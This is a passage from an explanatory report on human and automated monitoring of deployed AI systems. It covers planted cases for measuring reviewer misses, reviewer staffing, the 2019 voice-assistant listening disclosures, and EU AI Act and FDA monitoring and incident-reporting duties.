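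**Planted cases.** In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people became less willing to report them rather than less able to see them. Several attempts to correct this failed, but short practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people search better when targets were rare again. The practice probably also increases false alarms, because it makes people more willing to report a target.

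Teams can also use planted failures to measure how much reviewers miss. If a team hides 100 known failures in the normal queue and reviewers catch 70 of them along with 14 real failures, the queue probably contained about 14/0.7 = 20 real failures. The 95% Wilson interval for the catch rate runs from 60% to 78%, which gives 18 to 23 real failures. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones. The team must also leave the planted failures out when it calculates the system's failure rate.

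When Mackworth's participants alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance didn't decline. This schedule doubles the staff needed for continuous watching unless people can do other work in between. The mammography trial is a reason to measure whether reviewers' accuracy falls during a shift before introducing rotation.

**Independent first judgments.** In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step didn't lengthen the task. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues ran an experiment with 199 people, comparing explanations of an AI's advice with designs that made people think before accepting it, such as having them make their own decision before seeing the advice. These designs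 reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

A sensible compromise for a team with an automated grader is to hide the grader's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, then send disagreements to another person. Problems the grader correctly flags still get attention, and the human labels stay independent enough to measure the grader's errors.

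### How much people can read

At one minute per reply, reading a chatbot's 100,000 daily replies would take 1,667 hours, or 208 people working eight-hour shifts. Having three people judge each reply would take 625 people. A random sample of 1,000 replies, each judged once, would take about two people, and the sample doesn't need to grow with traffic. But sampling 300 replies from each of 50 slices of traffic would take 31 people. A coding agent's hour-long task may also take far more than a minute to judge.

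Participants in NIST's three workshops in April and May 2025 said that human review costs more, that organizations struggle to hire and train qualified people, and that new versions and users arrive faster than review teams can grow. They also said some companies see little reason to pay for monitoring unless customers demand it. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. Their paper reports participants' views and published work, and does not measure how often each problem occurs.

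The case for more automation is partly practical, because an automated grader can check every reply before the user sees it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI providers combine fast filters on live requests with slower checks on flagged conversations and periodic searches of the logs. People couldn't do this at the same scale. Automated checks also expose fewer private conversations to strangers.

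The main argument for keeping people in monitoring is that automated graders miss things. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure shows large gaps in automated coverage, but not how many wrong answers a grader would miss, since incidents in a cloud service include other kinds of failure. OpenAI's expert testers also sensed a problem with GPT-4o that the company's measurements had missed.

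Automation also creates human work, because somebody has to check the alerts. The grader in the earlier example, with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would flag 2,000 of 100,000 replies. Checking each flag for a minute would take about four people. About half of the flagged replies are real failures, which helps these reviewers because people miss the least when failures are common. Only about one in 380 of the replies that the grader clears is a failure, so the people who check a sample of these have a harder job and need the planted cases most.

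Even if automated graders do most of the counting, people still have to review a random sample and the riskiest cases. An organization that doesn't have the staff for this should reconsider how widely it uses the system. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### The people who listened to voice assistants

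In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of people around the world were listening to Alexa users. Newcomb (2019) explains in *The ‘Less Sexy Side’ of A.I* that the listeners transcribed requests, such as to turn off the lights or play Taylor Swift, to help Amazon improve the software. Amazon replied that the recordings came from random customers and that the reviewers couldn't identify them.

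Similar disclosures followed that summer. Apple's contractors graded Siri recordings for whether the user had activated Siri by accident and whether its reply was appropriate. The Guardian reported that the contractors sometimes overheard medical conversations. A reviewer of Google Assistant recordings gave more than 1,000 of them to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, which found 153 that Google's devices should never have made. Google said that its reviewers heard about 0.2% of recordings, which would be two million out of every billion. *How Amazon, Apple, Google, and Microsoft Created an Eavesdropping Explosion* (Vanian and Pressman, 2019) adds that Microsoft's contractors listened to Skype conversations to improve its translation service.

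The companies kept human review but changed how they asked for permission:

- Amazon revised its privacy policy to state that humans review a sample of requests. Users could refuse through a setting in the Alexa app.
- Apple suspended its review, apologized, and announced that it would use recordings only from people who opted in. Its own employees would do the listening.
- Google also paused its review and asked existing users to confirm that they agreed to it.

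Asking for permission protects users, but it can bias the sample, as can happen in a survey that only some users answer. Suppose 30% of users agree and 2% of their requests fail, while 4% of everyone else's do. A random sample of the permitted recordings will show a failure rate of about 2%, although the true rate is 3.4%.

The same questions apply to chatbot conversations, which often contain more personal detail. OpenAI's contractors read real conversations after software has removed names and addresses, but a description of an illness and a workplace may still identify someone. In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see and said it could keep reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Tools such as Anthropic's Clio summarize groups of conversations, which reduces the need for people to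 read individual ones.

Human review can also harm the reviewers. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for a filter that OpenAI was developing. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by US content moderators who said the work had harmed their mental health. A team that sends its most disturbing cases to human reviewers therefore has to plan for limited exposure and psychological support as well as accuracy.

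### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places its main monitoring duties on high-risk systems. These include systems used in recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most music recommenders and general chatbots fall outside this category. Four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
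| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer (the organization using the system) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system in use |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze data on performance throughout the system's life, following a written plan |
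| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

The usual deadline for reporting a serious incident is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition of a serious incident covers harm that has occurred, not near misses.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed many of these rules just before they were due to apply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit. They apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

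Articles 14 and 26 are in those sections, so their new dates are clear. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't mention. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define such systems are postponed, so in practice the duties to monitor and report probably start on the same dates.

A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterward, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and avoid these duties for as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged. This could discourage major repairs, which would conflict with the law's aim of making systems safer.

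Some other duties already apply, including a rule in force since August 2, 2026 that users must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that reporting and risk duties for the largest general-purpose models continue as planned.

The Act leaves most practical choices about monitoring to the provider. Article 72 doesn't set a sample size, a maximum error rate or a number of reviewers. Under the Omnibus, providers also no longer have to follow a European Commission template for their monitoring plans (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They can therefore fit a plan to their system, but two providers of similar hiring tools may measure such different things that nobody can compare the results. The Omnibus also makes fairness checks easier by letting more companies process sensitive data,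 such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

### What US rules require of medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI software that counts as a medical device. Manufacturers have 30 calendar days to report that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Since February 2, 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to gather feedback, handle complaints and correct faults.

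These rules work best when somebody notices a fault. A model that gradually misses more strokes may draw no complaints, because doctors can't tell which strokes a better model would have caught. The general rules don't specify how often manufacturers should measure accuracy or how large a decline is acceptable. The FDA can require studies of particular devices after approval. In draft guidance from January 2025, it also recommended plans for monitoring performance in use, but guidance isn't binding.

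Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a model. The manufacturer describes what it may change, how it will test each change and what the risks are. It can then retrain the model within those limits without a new application. This makes it easier to correct drift quickly, but the manufacturer still has to notice that an update is needed.

Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not legally a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. Monitoring this software is largely up to the developer and the hospital. The exemption depends on clinicians using their own judgment, which the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions often failed to do.
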